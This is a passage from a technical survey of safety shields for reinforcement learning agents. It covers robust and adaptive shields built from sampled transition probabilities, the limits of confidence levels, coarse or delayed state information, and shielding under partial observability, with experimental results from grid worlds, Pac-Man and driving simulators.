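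The theorem applies to shields whose decisions depend only on the path so far and the proposed action, not on what the agent would have done in the other room. The budget supplies this missing information, because an agent with a budget of 1 on the left has already committed to taking no risk on the right. The shield can require this commitment because dividing the budget is part of the agent's action. An existing agent that proposes only ordinary actions doesn't make this commitment, so someone has to choose the division for it.

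The software used in the experiments divides the budget itself. The agent selects a mixture of actions, and a fixed rule then raises the minimum budget of every next state by the same amount, as much as the current budget permits. In the two rooms, this gives each side 0.5. The agent therefore cannot always take the fatal action on the left and never on the right, although that policy is safe. The robot at the depot would receive 0.03 for the customer, where the budget is useless, and 0.13 for the ledge, which is too little to cross fast every time. The rule does not affect the safety proof, but it makes the tested shield stricter than the one in the optimality theorem.

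Limited data cause a further loss, because a policy can be safe in reality without being safe for every probability in the intervals. The paper bounds the resulting loss of reward. If the total reward always lies between −B and B and r(s) is exact, the best policy under the shield earns at most

2B · ηH / (κ + ηH)

less than the best safe policy. Here η is the largest distance between the true probabilities of an action's outcomes and any others that the intervals permit. H bounds the expected number of steps until the agent has either violated the specification or become permanently safe, and κ is the margin by which some policy stays below the threshold even in the worst case. The loss tends to zero as the intervals shrink. (These optimality results, unlike the safety proof, also depend on a condition on the fragment that the next case but one explains.)

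The bound is weak at realistic sample sizes. With H = 100, κ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the fraction is 1 / 1.1, or 0.91, so the bound is 1.8B, but the difference between any two policies is already at most 2B. Reducing the fraction to 0.05 would require an η of about 0.00005. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much the shield reduces reward in practice.

### Tests in six simulated environments

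Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran tests in two versions of each of three environments. In media streaming, the agent fills a data buffer at a fast or slow rate and loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. In the colour bomb grid world, it looks for coloured goal areas on a floor where it sometimes slips. In Pac-Man, it collects coins while avoiding one ghost.

| Environment | What counts as a violation | States in the safety model | Violation limit |
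|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | more than 50 fast steps in 100 | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, alternative | a randomly changing danger level above 20 | 2,222 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb | entering a bomb square | 225 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb with medics | not getting timely treatment after a bomb | 4,950 | 0.01 |
| Pac-Man | meeting the ghost | 4,624 | 0.05 |
| Slippery Pac-Man | meeting the ghost | 4,624 | 0.5 |

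In the version with medics, the agent must reach a medic within 10 steps of entering a bomb square and stay with a medic for one more step. A 22-state automaton tracks this rule. As in the earlier Pac-Man case, the safety model leaves out the coins.

The experiments compared four shields. One used the exact transition probabilities, and one treated point estimates as exact. The other two were robust shields with an overall confidence of 95%, one with a known transition graph and one that had to learn the graph using a known p_min. Each shield built from samples used between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The agents then trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm. The results are averages over three training runs, with 15 test episodes per evaluation.

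The shields built on point estimates often broke the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes, even though their agents frequently earned high rewards, for example in Pac-Man. Both kinds of robust shield met the threshold wherever they could be built. With few samples, their violation rates were well below the limit and their rewards were lower than necessary. With more samples, the rewards approached those under the shield with exact probabilities. In slippery Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield existed, as also happened for the robot with 1,000 samples. The shield whose graph had to be learned also needed a minimum amount of data before unseen transitions could be ruled out.

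The tests measure the loss of reward better than they confirm the safety limits. Each setting was tested for only 45 episodes, in three runs of 15. In the world with medics, a shield with a violation probability of 0.02, twice the limit, would have a 40% chance of no violation in 45 episodes. In Pac-Man, a shield with a risk exactly at the limit of 0.05 would appear to break it in about 39% of such tests. Some failures of the point-estimate shields could therefore be due to chance, but chance does not easily explain why the failures appear mainly at small sample sizes.

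The first media streaming environment is also a weak test of robustness. Whether the agent uses the fast rate more than 50 times depends only on its own choices, so errors in the estimated probabilities hardly matter to safety. The alternative version tests robustness better because its danger level changes at random, and even the slow rate raises it 40% of the time.

*ProSh* (2025) avoids the model altogether and uses a neural network, called a backup critic, to estimate the remaining risk. Its formal guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is, and its theory covers mainly deterministic environments. The robust shield requires more data and a finite model, but designers can calculate its confidence from the number of samples.

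Collecting that data can take millions of steps. In the colour bomb world, 20,000 samples for each of five actions in 225 squares would require 22.5 million simulated steps, many of them next to bombs. Such steps are harmless in a simulator but not with a real machine. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead collect the data while a shield is already in use, as the next case describes.

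### What the confidence level does not cover

The 95% confidence level accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample from the process that produced the data. If the agent later faces a different process, the confidence level no longer applies.

The environment may change after sampling. Suppose the robot's designers took 50,000 samples of the slow crossing in dry weather, and rain then raises the probability of falling from 0.05 to 0.15 per step. The interval from the dry-weather samples runs from about 0.04 to 0.06, so the shield still treats the slow crossing as safe enough. But the detour with a slow crossing now has a total risk of 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.06, which exceeds the threshold of 0.05. More dry-weather samples would have narrowed the interval without correcting this error.

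An inaccurate simulator causes a similar error from the start. If the simulated robot falls with probability 0.02 per slow step and the real one with 0.05, the Hoeffding interval after 1,000 samples extends to about 0.09 and happens to include the real value. After 50,000 samples, it extends only to about 0.03 and excludes the real value. The additional data make the model more accurate about the simulator but remove the margin that had covered the simulator's error.

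The confidence level also depends on the assumptions about which transitions are possible. If the designers supply a transition graph that omits a possible transition, the adversary cannot use that transition, however wide the other intervals are. If they rely on a p_min of 0.01 but some failure has a probability of 0.001, 1,000 samples of an action have a 37% chance of not containing it. The test for unseen transitions may then rule the failure out. If the same failure can occur at every step, its probability over 100 steps is almost 10%, twice the robot's entire budget. The designers cannot tell from the samples whether p_min is correct, because the samples are most likely to miss the transitions with probabilities below it.

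Sampling also cannot add a missing state to the model. If a warehouse model contains only trucks, the shield will have no interval for the probability of hitting a person, however many samples the designers take.

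## Five test environments: learning the model while the shield is in use

Brorholt and colleagues study the case where there is no simulator, so the agent has to gather data in the real environment, where its mistakes have consequences. The designers know the transition graph but none of its probabilities. They want few safety violations during training and a final policy that is safe and earns a high reward. These aims conflict because an agent that avoids every uncertain action never finds out which ones are safe or rewarding.

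### The learning loop

Training starts with an empty record of transitions and a shield computed without any data. The program then repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, normally taking the best action that the shield allows.
2. The program counts each observed transition and updates the agent's policy by Q-learning, the method from the Pac-Man case.
3. After every 1,000 episodes, it re-estimates the transition probabilities from all the counts so far.
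4. It computes a new shield from these estimates, and the agent continues under that shield.

The shield allows an action if the estimated risk of a violation within the next h steps is at most θ. By default, h is 100 and θ is 0.05. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows those with the lowest estimated risk, with a tolerance of 0.01. This happens most of the time at the start, because without data almost every action seems to exceed the limit.

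The shield builds on one designed for agents that learn only from existing records (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*). To keep the calculation tractable, that earlier shield does not account for risks the agent has already taken, so small permitted risks can add up over an episode, as they did for the drone.

### Cautious and optimistic estimates

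Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways of turning counts into probabilities. One is a best estimate without any interval. Another uses Hoeffding intervals, as in the previous case, with an overall confidence of 90%. Their default is the method of linearly updating intervals from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022). It gives each unknown transition a starting interval from l to u and treats that interval as if it were worth n earlier samples. If a transition then occurs k times in N new samples, the new interval runs from

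(n · l + k) / (n + N) to (n · u + k) / (n + N).

Brorholt and colleagues set n to 10, or to 5 if the new data conflict with the interval. Suppose the starting interval runs from almost 0 to 1, and a robot slips 50 times in 1,000 steps. The new interval runs from about 0.050 to 0.059, whereas the Hoeffding interval would extend to 0.12 at the error of 0.0001 used earlier.

The narrow interval has no confidence level, and *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that a model learned this way is not guaranteed to include the true MDP. If the true probability of slipping is 0.05, the interval after 1,000 samples contains it only about 46% of the time. Most misses are harmless because the interval lies too high, but in about 8% of cases its upper end is below the true probability. (These figures are not from either paper.) The intervals approach the true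 probabilities as the number of samples grows without limit, provided the environment stays the same.

With either type of interval, a cautious shield (the default) assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals permit, and an optimistic shield assumes the best.

### Why an untried action stays untried

Suppose a robot comes to a fork once per episode. It has taken the left path 500 times and fallen 15 times, so the interval for the probability of falling there runs from 0.029 to 0.049. The cautious shield allows this path. The robot has never taken the right path, where the interval still runs from almost 0 to 1, so the shield blocks it.

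The right path may be much safer. But a cautious shield uses only the upper end of the interval, so it treats an untried action the same as one that is always fatal. As long as the shield blocks the right path, the robot collects no data on it and the interval never narrows. More training only makes the estimate for the left path more precise.

Brorholt and colleagues found that the plain loop can fail in practice because a cautious shield may close off large parts of the environment from the start, including parts that are safe.

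An optimistic shield can instead allow a dangerous path for too long. It allows the right path until the data show that the path is too dangerous even at the most favorable probability in the interval, and it uses new data only at the next update. If the right path is deadly one time in five, the robot could fall about 200 times in the first 1,000 episodes, unless it learns from the penalties for falling to avoid the path sooner.

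### Random steps outside the shield

The authors therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps. On those steps, it picks at random from all available actions, including those that the shield blocks. On the other steps, it chooses only actions that the shield allows.

At the fork, the robot then takes the right path about once in 40 visits. If it never falls there, the upper end of the interval drops to 0.05 after 190 tries, which takes about 7,600 episodes. Hoeffding intervals at the earlier error of 0.0001 would require about 2,000 tries, or 80,000 episodes. If the right path has a fall probability of 0.2, the robot falls about 38 times in its first 190 tries. (These numbers are again only illustrative, and they assume that nothing beyond the fork is dangerous.)

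Brorholt and colleagues compared this with a version in which even the random actions had to come from the shield's list. The agent then generally stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. This made little difference to the reward in some environments, because the first route was good enough, but it kept the agent from finding better routes in two others, antlion and gravity.

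The random steps remove any guarantee during training. An episode of 100 steps contains five of them on average, and 99% of such episodes contain at least one. Suppose a robot walks 20 steps along the edge of a pit and can move in four directions, one of which leads into the pit. Random steps alone give it a 22% chance of falling, even if the shield's model is perfect. In the Pac-Man experiments, even random moves came from the list of allowed actions.

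Brorholt and colleagues suggest that the agent could explore less wastefully by favouring states and actions with little data instead of choosing uniformly at random, or by starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter over time. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) changes how the shield is built so that it does not prevent necessary exploration. All three approaches still let the agent take some actions before anyone knows how dangerous they are.

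The random steps can stop when training ends, but the shield is then only as reliable as its estimates. Heck and colleagues write that learned safety models could be combined with their own shields to give provable safety if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed. The Hoeffding intervals have such a guarantee, but the default intervals do not.

### The environments and the comparison

| Environment | States | Task | Danger |
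|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | keep a vertical distance from a passing plane | the other plane changes altitude at random, and the agent's own aircraft sometimes fails to respond |
| Antlion | 400 | lead an ant around a predator to a goal | the ant may slip towards the predator, more often when it is close |
| Sinkholes | 400 | reach goals with different rewards | the agent may slip in a random direction and fall into a hole |
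| Crossroads | 202 | choose one of two roads and follow it for 100 steps | on the more rewarding road, every step may end in an unsafe state |
| Gravity | 2,000 | visit a series of checkpoints near a gravity well | the well may drag the agent in, more often when it is close |

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations and repeated each run 100 times. The configurations differed in features such as the type of estimate, the horizon and the time between updates. They compared the adaptive shield with two baselines. One was an unshielded agent that received a penalty for each violation. The other, which they call the oracle, had a shield computed by the same method from the true probabilities.

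They measured the final policy's reward over 1,000 episodes and used a model checker to calculate the exact probability that the policy produces an unsafe episode. The exact calculation makes the safety results more precise than those of most earlier cases, but it requires the true model, so designers who really did not know the probabilities could not repeat it.

In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle's shield did. The agent without a shield was generally less safe. Despite a strong penalty, its final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes at the crossroads and 99.2% near the gravity well. Brorholt and colleagues explain that frequent rewards outweighed the rarer penalties. Discounting probably contributed too. The agent multiplied future rewards and penalties by 0.9 for each step of delay, so at the crossroads a penalty 50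 steps away counted for only about 0.5% of its size.

The gravity environment shows most clearly what it costs not to know the probabilities.

| Gravity: final policy | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Oracle shield | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive shield, default settings | 8.27 | 4.0% |

The agent faced similar risk with the adaptive shield and the oracle's shield, but it earned less than half as much reward with the adaptive one. With cautious Hoeffding intervals, the agent had no unsafe episodes, but its average reward was −2.56. Every step in this environment carries a small penalty and the agent may leave early, so it probably left without visiting many checkpoints.

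Updating the shield also disrupted learning. In the antlion, sinkholes and gravity environments, the reward dropped temporarily after updates, with the largest drop after the first update, at 1,000 episodes. The agent has to adapt its policy to each new shield, and the convergence argument from the water tank does not cover a changing shield.

### How far ahead the shield has to look

Jansen and colleagues used a ten-step horizon for every maze, whereas Brorholt and colleagues varied the horizon from 6 to 200 steps and kept θ at 0.05. The next table shows the results for the two environments where changing the horizon affected safety most.

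| Horizon in steps | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 12 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 23.16 | 33.3% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 150 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 3.81 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

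At the crossroads, the agent makes its only important decision at the start and then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. A shield with a horizon of 75 steps does not account for the last quarter of the road. It therefore allows the dangerous road, and when the remaining danger comes within the horizon, the agent can no longer change roads. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the final policy was as unsafe as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, the shield's calculation covers the whole road, and the agent took the safe road.

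Much of the danger probably lies late on the road, which fits the paper's description of the environment as an example of deferred risk. If the risk were the same at every step, a total of 40.1% over 100 steps would mean about 0.5% per step, or 6% over 12 steps. A 12-step shield with correct estimates would then have blocked the road, since its limit is 5%.

Near the gravity well, the agent can change course at any time, and the results change gradually as the horizon grows. Later checkpoints are riskier, and a longer horizon takes more of that risk into account in each decision. Lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also reduced the agent's reward by 95%.

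Part of this effect comes from the fixed limit. If the risk is spread evenly, a limit of 0.05 over 6 steps permits about 0.85% per step, while the same limit over 200 steps permits only about 0.026%. Designers therefore need to choose the horizon and the limit together. Cautious estimates make the shield even stricter over long horizons, because the errors in the estimates add up. If the upper ends of the intervals overstate the chance of a crash by 0.001 at each step, the estimated risk is too high by about 0.006 over 6 steps and by as much as 0.18 over 200.

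In the other environments, the horizon hardly affected safety. Aircraft episodes last only 20 steps, so looking further ahead cannot change anything, and 8.2 or 8.3% were unsafe at every horizon. For the antlion, the share of unsafe episodes was lowest at the shortest and longest horizons, 6 and 200 steps, at 3.1%, and highest at 50 steps, at 4.9%. A longer horizon therefore does not always make the final policy safer when the agent learns the model while using the shield.

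### When caution makes the policy less safe

In the aircraft environment, the final policies based on cautious intervals were unsafe in more than 8% of episodes, well above the θ of 0.05. With one of the less cautious estimates, only 5.2% of episodes were unsafe. The agent with the default shield took slightly more risk than the agent with the oracle shield and earned a slightly higher reward.

The fork in the robot's path helps explain this. Early in training, the agent finds a route that is acceptable but not especially safe. As it uses the route often, the intervals along it narrow, and the route begins to look safer than any other. The cautious shield then forces the agent to stay on it, even though a route the agent has hardly tried may be safer. An optimistic shield leaves other routes open until experience indicates that they are too risky, so the agent has a better chance of finding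 the safer one. The agent also visits high-reward states more often, so the cautious shield rates them as safer than lower-reward states with little data.

The shield's estimates were also less accurate in the aircraft environment than in the other four. The other plane moves at random, and learning its behaviour takes more data than learning the position-dependent risks of a fixed obstacle. The default shield mostly relied on the fallback, which does not enforce the 5% limit, whereas in the other environments it usually found an action within that limit after one or two updates.

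The time between updates had a similar effect. When the program updated the shield every 250 episodes, 12.9% of aircraft episodes were unsafe under the final policy, compared with 8.3% for updates every 1,000 episodes and 7.0% for every 2,000. The same explanation fits, since an early update commits the agent to a route based on less data. In the gravity environment, however, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 3.5% to 8.2% when the interval increased from 1,500 to 2,000 episodes. In the sinkholes environment, the reward was highest, at 84.78, with updates every 500 episodes, compared with 57.05 at the default interval. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single interval is best for all environments, and designers would have to find a good one by trial, which may itself cause violations.

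### Learning a shield without a transition graph

Knowing the transition graph helps the adaptive shield greatly. At the crossroads, for example, no unsafe state can be reached from the safe road, so the shield can classify that road as safe before the agent takes its first step. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) starts without a known MDP. Its program learns one from the agent's recorded runs, builds a shield from it, and repeats both steps as more runs come in.

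In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) estimate that this earlier method needs about 10,000 episodes before it improves safety. Their own method, ADVICE, needs between 500 and 1,000 episodes and does not use an MDP. It is a post-shield for agents with continuous states and actions, such as a robot car that chooses its speed and steering.

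By default, the agent first acts for 1,000 episodes without a shield. ADVICE labels an action as unsafe if it led directly to a crash, and as safe if it was the first action of an episode or led directly to success. It leaves all other actions unlabelled. A neural network then learns to represent each labelled pair of state and action as a point, so that safe and unsafe pairs lie far apart. When the agent proposes an action, ADVICE finds the five nearest labelled points and allows the action if at least four of them are safe. It raises this threshold to five when crashes become more frequent than usual and lowers it when they become rarer, but never below three.

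If a proposal fails the test, ADVICE tries a set of alternatives and carries out the one with the highest expected reward among those that pass. If none passes, it carries out the original action, whereas the fallback of Brorholt and colleagues would choose the least dangerous action.

The labels also contain little information about danger further ahead. A crash into a wall may have become unavoidable many steps earlier, when the car sped up, but only the last action before the crash is labelled "unsafe". A model checker would trace the danger back to the decision to speed up, as it did for the dead end in Pac-Man.

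Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on simulated driving tasks with five runs per method. It had about half as many violations as the comparison methods. Their main comparison starts after the 1,000 unshielded episodes, but they report that ADVICE still ended with fewer violations than a penalty method that was active from the first episode. In a task with randomly placed obstacles, the car still crashed 50 to 58 times in 1,000 episodes, depending on how quickly ADVICE adjusted its strictness. Turning the shield on earlier avoids some crashes at the start, but gives it fewer examples to learn from and makes it less effective afterwards.

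The method gives up any limit on the probability of a violation. Bethell and colleagues prove instead that the probability of misclassifying an action is at most

exp(−γ² / (2σ²)),

where γ is the smallest distance between a safe and an unsafe point, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the network's representation. The proof assumes that this noise follows a Gaussian distribution. If γ is three times σ, the bound is about 1.1%, and if the two are equal it is 61%. Even an error rate of 1.1% would make at least one misclassification likely in an episode of 100 steps, if the errors were independent. The designers also cannot calculate the bound before the unshielded episodes are over, because γ depends on the crashes that the agent has by then already had.

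## Delayed and partial observation: states the fragment fails to tell apart

With enough data, designers can correct a wrong probability, but more data does not help if the states of the fragment are too coarse. When the delivery robot's model left out the battery, its shield assigned the slow crossing the same risk with weak brakes as with strong ones. A model checker can solve such a fragment without numerical error and still report a risk that is wrong for the robot's actual situation. A similar error occurs if the fragment has the right states but the shield receives late or incomplete information about which one the system is in.

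### When two states may share one risk

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give exact conditions under which a shield computed on a fragment is also safe in the full MDP. The designers map every state of the full MDP to a state of the fragment, and many full states usually share one fragment state. Any two full states s and t that they merge in this way must agree in three respects:

- The same labels, such as "pit" or "alarm", hold in both, so the two states agree on what is unsafe.
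- The agent has the same actions in both.
- For each action a and each fragment state X, P(X | s, a) = P(X | t, a), where P(X | s, a) is the total probability of moving from s to any of the full states merged into X.

The condition on probabilities concerns only these totals. A slow step may take the robot's battery from 50% to 49% in one state and from 20% to 19% in another. The designers can still merge the two states if the step leads to the pit, the ledge and the customer with the same probabilities in both. If weak brakes raise the probability of reaching the pit from 0.05 to 0.15 at the lower battery level, the designers have to keep the states separate.

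When the conditions hold, the safety proof covers every policy that complies with the shield, including policies that use information missing from the fragment. This matters because the agent often observes more than the shield does.

Suppose a driving agent's action relies on brakes that fail 1% of the time on dry roads and 20% of the time on wet ones, and that 10% of roads are wet. In a fragment that leaves out the road surface, the action has a single risk of 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.029, or 2.9%. A shield with a limit of 5% therefore allows the action even on wet roads, where its risk is four times the limit.

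The 2.9% is correct as an average over all roads, but that average depends on where the agent drives. If wet roads are emptier and therefore faster, an agent that observes the surface may learn to prefer them, and its risk then approaches 20%. The shield cannot respond to this because its model has only one state for both surfaces.

Taking more samples from the usual mix of roads narrows the shield's confidence interval around the average risk for that mix, which is lower than the risk on wet roads. After 1,000 samples, the Hoeffding interval from the earlier case would extend to about 0.10, which excludes the true risk on wet roads. After 50,000 samples, it would extend only to about 0.04, and even a robust shield would allow the action.

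A robust MDP can repair the fragment if the designers know that the merged states differ. The merged states need to share only a set of possible probabilities, rather than the exact probabilities. The designers can let the failure probability lie anywhere between 1% and 20% on every road, and the adversary will choose 20%. The shield is then safe on wet roads, but it also blocks the action on the nine roads in ten that are dry. With a sensor for the road surface, the designers could split the state in two, and the shield could allow the action on dry roads.

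If the fragment merges a safe state with an unsafe one, the designers have to separate them or treat both as unsafe. Wider sets of probabilities do not solve this problem.

A fragment can also satisfy all three conditions and still reduce the reward the agent can earn. The optimality theorems of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore also require that each history in the fragment correspond to only one history in the full MDP. The drone's fragment violates this requirement because it does not record whether a parcel is late. If it did, a budget shield could assign 0.271 to late parcels and 0.1 to the rest, which would let the drone take both shortcuts with late parcels only. Without that information, every parcel starts with a budget of 0.2. The drone stays safe, but the shield blocks the second shortcut even for late parcels, which rules out the policy above although it is also safe.

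### A ghost that speeds up

The fragment that Jansen and colleagues built for Pac-Man leaves out the dots, which do not affect the ghosts in their model but do in the original arcade game. According to Mental Floss' *Up Your Pac-Man Game by Learning the Different Strategies of Each Ghost*, the red ghost, Blinky, speeds up slightly when 20 dots are left and again when 10 are left, and the first increase comes earlier at higher levels. Blinky also stops its periodic retreats to a corner of the maze. On the first level, the second increase makes it faster than Pac-Man. The dots also influence when some other ghosts leave their pen at the start of that level.

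For the arcade game, a shield whose model omits the dots would therefore underestimate the danger near the end of a level. Suppose Pac-Man is running down a long corridor with Blinky one cell behind. Blinky never catches up at equal speeds, but if it covers 11 cells in the time Pac-Man covers 10, it closes the gap within ten moves, the horizon that Jansen and colleagues used.

To satisfy the condition on probabilities exactly, the fragment would have to include the position of every dot, which would make it as large as the full MDP again. Adding only Blinky's current speed to each state violates the condition. Eating a dot makes Blinky faster if 21 dots are left but not if 100 are left, so states with the same speed can lead to states with different speeds. Recording the exact number of dots is not enough either, because the number falls only if the next cell still contains a dot.

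A worst-case set avoids this. The fragment records only the number of dots left, and an adversary decides after each of Pac-Man's moves whether that number stays the same or falls by one. This covers every arrangement of dots, though it makes the shield somewhat more cautious. Pac-Man can eat at most ten dots within a ten-step horizon, so on the first level Blinky cannot speed up within the horizon while more than 30 are left. The fragment would therefore need only the counts from 0 to 30 and one value for "more than 30", which makes it at most 32 times as large. Recording which dots are left would instead double its size for every dot in the maze.

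### Braking on old data

A shield can use the wrong state when its data arrive late, even if the model distinguishes every relevant state. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) built shields that allow for such delays in simulated cars. In their model, one step lasts half a second and a car brakes at 2 m/s².

An example that is not from the paper shows the effect of a delay. A car drives at 10 m/s towards a person standing on the road. Braking at 2 m/s², it needs 10² / (2 · 2) = 25 metres to stop. A shield that assumes its data are current lets the car coast until the reported distance is 25 metres and then makes it brake. If the data are 1.5 seconds old, the car has already travelled another 15 metres and has only 10 metres left. It hits the person at √(10² − 2 · 2 · 10) = 7.7 m/s, or about 28 km/h.

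| Age of the data | Real distance when braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m | no impact |
| 0.5 s | 20 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 15 m | 6.3 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 10 m | 7.7 m/s |

When data is delayed, a person measured at 25 metres could actually be at any of several distances. The shield treats all these distances as the same state and makes the decision that is right for 25 metres.

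If the designers know the length of the delay, the shield can subtract the 15 metres, because it has a record of what the car has done since the measurement. It has no such record for the person. In the paper's model, a pedestrian can move 1 metre per step in any direction, so the person may be up to 3 metres closer after 1.5 seconds. The car therefore has to start braking at a reading of 43 metres, or earlier if the person may keep walking towards it while it brakes. If the person has stood still, the car brakes 3 metres earlier than necessary.

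### Adding the delay to the game

Cano Córdoba and colleagues start with the same kind of game as for the water tank. With a delay, the agent must choose its next action based on the last state it received and the actions it has taken since then. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still avoid every unsafe state, whatever the environment did during the delay and does afterwards.

A direct way to solve this game is to add the list of recent actions to each state. A car that can accelerate, brake or coast has 27 possible lists for a delay of three steps, and each further step triples the number. The paper instead uses a method by Chen and colleagues that increases the delay one step at a time. If the agent cannot stay safe from a state with a delay of one step, it cannot with two steps either, so the program removes that state before increasing the delay. The worst-case running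 time still grows exponentially with the delay, but the method is much faster in practice.

When the shield blocks an action, it may have several safe replacements. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare two ways of choosing one, by robustness and by controllability. A state's robustness is the fewest steps in which the system could reach an unsafe state, and its controllability is the longest delay under which the agent can still stay safe from there. Because the shield does not have the current state, it picks the action with the highest average robustness or controllability over all the states the system could be in. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes how the solution of the game can also provide a list of allowed actions for a pre-shield.

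The guarantee depends on an upper limit on the delay. If the designers assume a delay of at most one second, but a congested network delivers a measurement after two, the car may already be too close to stop. A higher limit would cover this case but make the shield more cautious all the time.

### Results in the driving simulator

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, after making its standard driver more reckless. In one scenario, the shielded car and another car approach a crossing without traffic lights. The model records each car's speed and its distance from the crossing, which gives about 1.15 million states. The designers assumed stronger acceleration and weaker brakes than the cars had, to allow for differences between this coarse model and the simulator.

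The shielded car avoided a collision in every scenario tested, with various starting positions and speeds. Without a delay, the shield made the car brake once, until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it intervened earlier and for longer in total, and it often switched on and off several times during one approach. This happened because the shield always guarded against the worst the other driver might have done, and newer data often showed that the driver had done something less dangerous.

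In another scenario, with pedestrians near a crosswalk, the specification was that the car had to drive at 2 m/s or slower within 5 metres of any pedestrian who was closer to the crosswalk than the car was. The car never violated this specification, and it again braked earlier when the delay was longer. Computing the shield took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. For the crossing with two cars, computing the shield with a delay of three steps took 167 seconds.

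In the pedestrian scenario, the simulation sometimes reached states in which the shield allowed no action, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute to rounding errors in the discrete model. A correct shield of this kind always allows at least one action while the simulator stays within the model, so the simulator must have left it. The proof therefore did not fully cover these runs, and the absence of violations is experimental evidence that the safety margins were wide enough.

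A simpler grid world shows how much a delay worsens the results. A robot collects treasures while a child chases it, and the shield has to prevent collisions. The next table gives averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps with a shield that maximizes robustness.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
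| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures because the shield kept it farther from the child's last known position. Shields that maximize controllability gave similar results and usually chose the same replacement actions. None of these experiments measures how often a shield that ignored the delay would have failed, so they do not show how many collisions the precautions prevented.

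### Keeping track of every possible state

When observations are delayed, an agent learns which state it was in once the data arrive, but a robot with poor sensors may never find out exactly where it is. The usual model for such a robot is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which extends an MDP with a set of observations and the probability O(z | s) of observing z in state s. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) constructs shields for POMDPs and combines them with several deep-learning agents.

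Their shield works with the belief support, which is the set of all states that are compatible with the actions and observations so far. If this set is B, the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new set is

B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 }.

This update requires only the possible transitions and observations, not their probabilities. The shield allows an action only if, from every belief support that may follow, the agent can still be certain of avoiding all bad states.

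A corridor with six cells illustrates this. The example is not from the paper, but it resembles one of its test environments. There is a wall to the left of cell 1 and a trap in cell 6. Each move takes the robot one or two cells, and the robot detects only whether it has fallen into the trap. It starts in cell 1 or 2. After one move to the right, it may be in cell 2, 3 or 4. Another move to the right could take it from cell 4 into the trap, so the shield blocks that move even if the robot is really in cell 2.

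The shield lets the robot get closer to the trap once the robot has narrowed down its location. If it moves left three times, the set shrinks to {1, 2, 3}, then {1, 2} and finally {1}, because the wall stops it. From cell 1, the shield allows two moves to the right, which lead first to {2, 3} and then to {3, 4, 5}.

The shield treats every state in the set alike, however unlikely. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the robot is in cell 4, the shield blocks the move just as it would if the robot were certainly there. The water tank's shield did not use probabilities either. Such a shield would be no use for the car whose brakes sometimes fail, because the action is never completely safe on either surface.

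### What the model must contain

Carr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of specification. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the model may contain extra transitions but must include every real one, as with the water tank.

Their shields also try to keep the agent out of dead ends, where it is safe but can no longer reach its goal. This works only if the model has exactly the same transitions as the environment. Suppose the model contains a door that may open, but the real door is jammed. The shield would let the robot enter a room whose only exit is that door, and the robot would wait there forever. Even with a correct model, the agent is certain to reach the goal only if it keeps trying every allowed action, and there is no limit on how long this may take.

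The model must also correctly describe what the agent can observe. If a worn sensor sometimes misses a trap but never does in the model, a miss causes the update to remove the trap's cell from the set of possible positions, even though the robot may be there. A later decision can then be wrong even though every transition in the model is correct.

### Results with limited sensors

Carr and colleagues tested six environments, most of them grid worlds. In one, a rover has noisy readings of its position and battery. In another, an agent that can see only a short distance has to escape a faster robot, but the agent can stop to scan the whole grid. The next table gives the results for one learning algorithm, REINFORCE, averaged over the six environments. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation.

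| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

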